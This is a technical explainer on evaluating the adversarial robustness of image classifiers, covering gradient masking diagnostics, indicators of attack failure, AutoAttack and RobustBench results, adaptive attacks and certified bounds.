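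Gomes plotted the loss along the direction of the gradient. The loss rose quickly and stayed high for an undefended model, and rose much less for a robust one. For a model with gradient masking, it rose sharply near the image and then fell again, as it did for the models that collapsed during one-step training.

A loss surface shows how the loss changes along two directions instead of one. Zhang and colleagues chose one direction that led to an adversarial example and a random one at right angles to it, then computed the loss over a grid of their combinations. For "Ensemble everything everywhere", the surface was covered in spikes. Fixing the model's random draw made it much smoother but left a large dip that could trap an attack. Averaging over many draws also smoothed the overall shape, but small spikes remained.

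Such a plot can reveal masking but is poor evidence of its absence. It covers only two directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, and drawing it this way requires already having an adversarial example.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six tests that software can run automatically.

| Problem | Warning sign | Remedy |
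|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a stand-in for the faulty operation |
| Noisy loss | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over many points or random draws |
| Wrong result returned | The last image doesn't fool the model, but an earlier one did | Keep the best image |
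| Search stopped too soon | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the search |
| Search gets stuck | The attack fails even without a norm bound | Change the loss function |

Suppose an attack lowers its loss from 5 to 1, and its best loss ten steps before the end was 1.1. The last ten steps account for 0.1 of the total decrease of 4, or 2.5%, so the attack stopped too soon.

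An attack can find an adversarial example but return a later, harmless image, and this error is easy to miss. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks. In the original evaluation of one defence, the error affected 23% of the images.

Under the protocol, the evaluator first checks the gradient and the noise on ten images, because a full attack is pointless if either is faulty. After the full run, the evaluator checks for a wrong result, an early stop and an ignored component. If the attack still fails and these checks don't explain why, the evaluator removes the norm bound.

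Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defences, using 100 images for each. Most of the defences had known errors in their original evaluations. The indicators flagged all seven, and fixing the problems reduced robust accuracy from between 32% and 95% to at most 9%. No indicator flagged PGD on an undefended network, where robust accuracy was 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, where it was 48%.

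The result of the test without a norm bound is more debatable for six newer defences, most of them from RobustBench. Auto-PGD failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. But Gomes's unbounded PGD reduced accuracy to zero on one of these defences, which was trained with extra unlabelled data. Auto-PGD sets its first step from ε, so removing the bound also changes how it searches, which may explain some of the failures. The unbounded search was poor, but the robust accuracy measured at 8/255 could still be roughly right.

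### Planting an adversarial example

Most of these tests can't establish whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) solve this by changing the model so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the budget.

In the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, the evaluator keeps the defended network but replaces its last layer, then trains the new layer so that every test image has a nearby point with a different classification. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the altered model. Since such a point always exists, any failure to find one is due to a flaw in the attack.

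The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed on only 60% of images. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the planted example may be easier to find than the defence's own adversarial examples.

### A defence that passes the checklist

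Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample.

The defence, parametric noise injection, adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how strong the noise should be. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues combined it with adversarial training and trained versions on 100 ImageNet classes. The table compares one version with the same network without noise, at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

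| Attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| One step | 61.7% | 71.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| PGD, gradient averaged over 25 draws | – | 44.5% |

(Averaging makes no difference to a network without noise, because every draw gives the same gradient.)

The noise seemed to add almost 10 points of robustness under PGD, but PGD with averaged gradients showed that it had removed more than 6. All five versions of the defence did worse than the plain network under averaged PGD, at both budgets tested. On a vision transformer, the drop was only 1 to 2 points.

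The checklist probably missed this because the noise weakened the gradient without making it useless. PGD still did better than a one-step attack, though less well than it should have. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but note that even this may not catch every case.

### Can masking be measured on a scale?

Masking can be partial, which is a reason to use a score instead of yes-or-no checks. Gomes tested several scores and preferred two. One is the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a one-step attack and from PGD, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The other compares successive PGD iterations in the same way. Both should be high if the first gradient is a good guide to the rest of the search.

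At a budget of 8/255, the similarity between one-step and PGD perturbations was 0.72 for the model trained with PGD at that budget, 0.45 for the model trained with adversarial interpolation, and 0.07 for the model trained with one-step attacks at 16/255. Computing the score takes far less time than running AutoAttack.

But an ordinary undefended network scored 0.06, even though PGD fooled it on every image. A low score therefore indicates that the gradient changes direction quickly, which can happen in a network that doesn't appear robust. Gomes also found that scores depend on the network's architecture, so an evaluator needs a robust model of the same type for comparison. The score also relies on PGD finding a good direction. If masking gives PGD bad directions throughout the attack, the two perturbations could match even though both are wrong.

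### What does passing the tests show?

Passing all of these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust, although failing one can prove that an attack is too weak. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", because some of the strongest defences don't pass every item and a useless defence could. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known types of bugs but can't guarantee that none remain.

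Passing these checks rules out some explanations for a high robust accuracy, such as a missing gradient or too few attack steps. This makes the result a more credible upper bound, but how close it is to the true robust accuracy depends on how hard someone has tried to break that particular defence.

### AutoAttack

Evaluators often make mistakes when they choose attacks and settings themselves. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

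- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), also for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, for 5,000 queries.

The other loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It subtracts the highest other logit from the correct class's logit, divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and reverses the sign. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5 but changes the margin loss from −1 to −100. A model therefore can't weaken the attack just by producing larger logits. The version in AutoAttack subtracts the target class's logit instead of the highest other logit and adjusts the denominator.

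Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 models. They ran the same attacks on every model without tuning, so the results were comparable. For these reasons, RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its common test and has used it on more than 120 models.

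The four attacks also have different weaknesses. The next table compares the two losses on four defences that Pintor and colleagues tested. They used untargeted Auto-PGD, and the last column gives the result after they fixed the original attack.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
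| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejected inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Largest activations only | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |

Cross-entropy loss failed completely against distillation, and DLR loss did badly against both defences that reject suspicious inputs. On the last defence, even the better of the two losses gave a robust accuracy 19 points too high.

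### Where an adaptive attack is still needed

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It is least reliable on defences that use randomness, steps without a useful derivative, or a separate detector. An adaptive attack removed most of the robustness that "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed under AutoAttack.

To design an adaptive attack, an evaluator first asks why the defence might stop existing attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue that the attacker should know everything about the defence except perhaps a small secret that is easy to replace, such as a fresh random draw. This follows a principle from cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret.

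AutoAttack now warns users about randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a model if Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that this flag can miss a faulty evaluation, because black-box attacks often fail too. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, therefore invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly so that developers don't design defences to resist AutoAttack alone. The leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack result and the best known result for each defence, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which also searches automatically for better combinations of the same kinds of attack.

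RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The older copy of its leaderboard in *Initial Query* is undated but includes papers from 2022. In that copy, the models ranked 29th to 33rd classified 87% to 90% of ordinary images correctly and had robust accuracies of about 59% to 60%. The 33rd had 58.63% under AutoAttack and 58.50% under a stronger evaluation, so AutoAttack was nearly as effective as the best known attack on that model. Leading models have scored higher, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues described the 72% claimed for "Ensemble everything everywhere" as close to or above the best result at the time.

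Zhang and colleagues believe that breaking a new defence no longer requires new ideas, only the rigorous use of known ones, and they blame inflated claims mainly on poor methodology. The 2026 papers on MEFA and Auto-ART support this, since both trace overestimates of purification defences' robustness to approximate or incorrect gradients. Independent checks were also scarce in 2019, when Carlini and colleagues estimated in their guidelines that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed defences.

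### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer for a given image. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.5 logits, and a proof shows that the lead can shrink by at most 5 logits per unit of perturbation. Then no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can cause an error. If the proof can only establish a limit of 10 logits per unit, it guarantees the answer only for perturbations smaller than 0.15, even if the model is robust to much larger ones.

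Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose certificates prove the model robust on 400 of 1,000 test images, and the model gets 450 others wrong under attack. True robust accuracy is then between 40% and 55%, because the other 150 images are unresolved. Gradient masking can raise the upper bound by making attacks fail, but it can't raise the lower bound, because a certificate's proof doesn't depend on searching for an adversarial example.

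Certificates are harder to obtain. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that most certification methods worked only on networks designed for them, and that verifying even a modest ordinary network often took too much computation. The best uncertified defences had much higher estimated robustness. Randomised smoothing, which combines the model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, but it may need 1,000 predictions per image instead of one.

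A certificate also covers only the images that someone has checked. Attacks are still necessary because the proof or its code can contain errors. If an attack finds a valid adversarial example inside the certified radius, the certificate is wrong.
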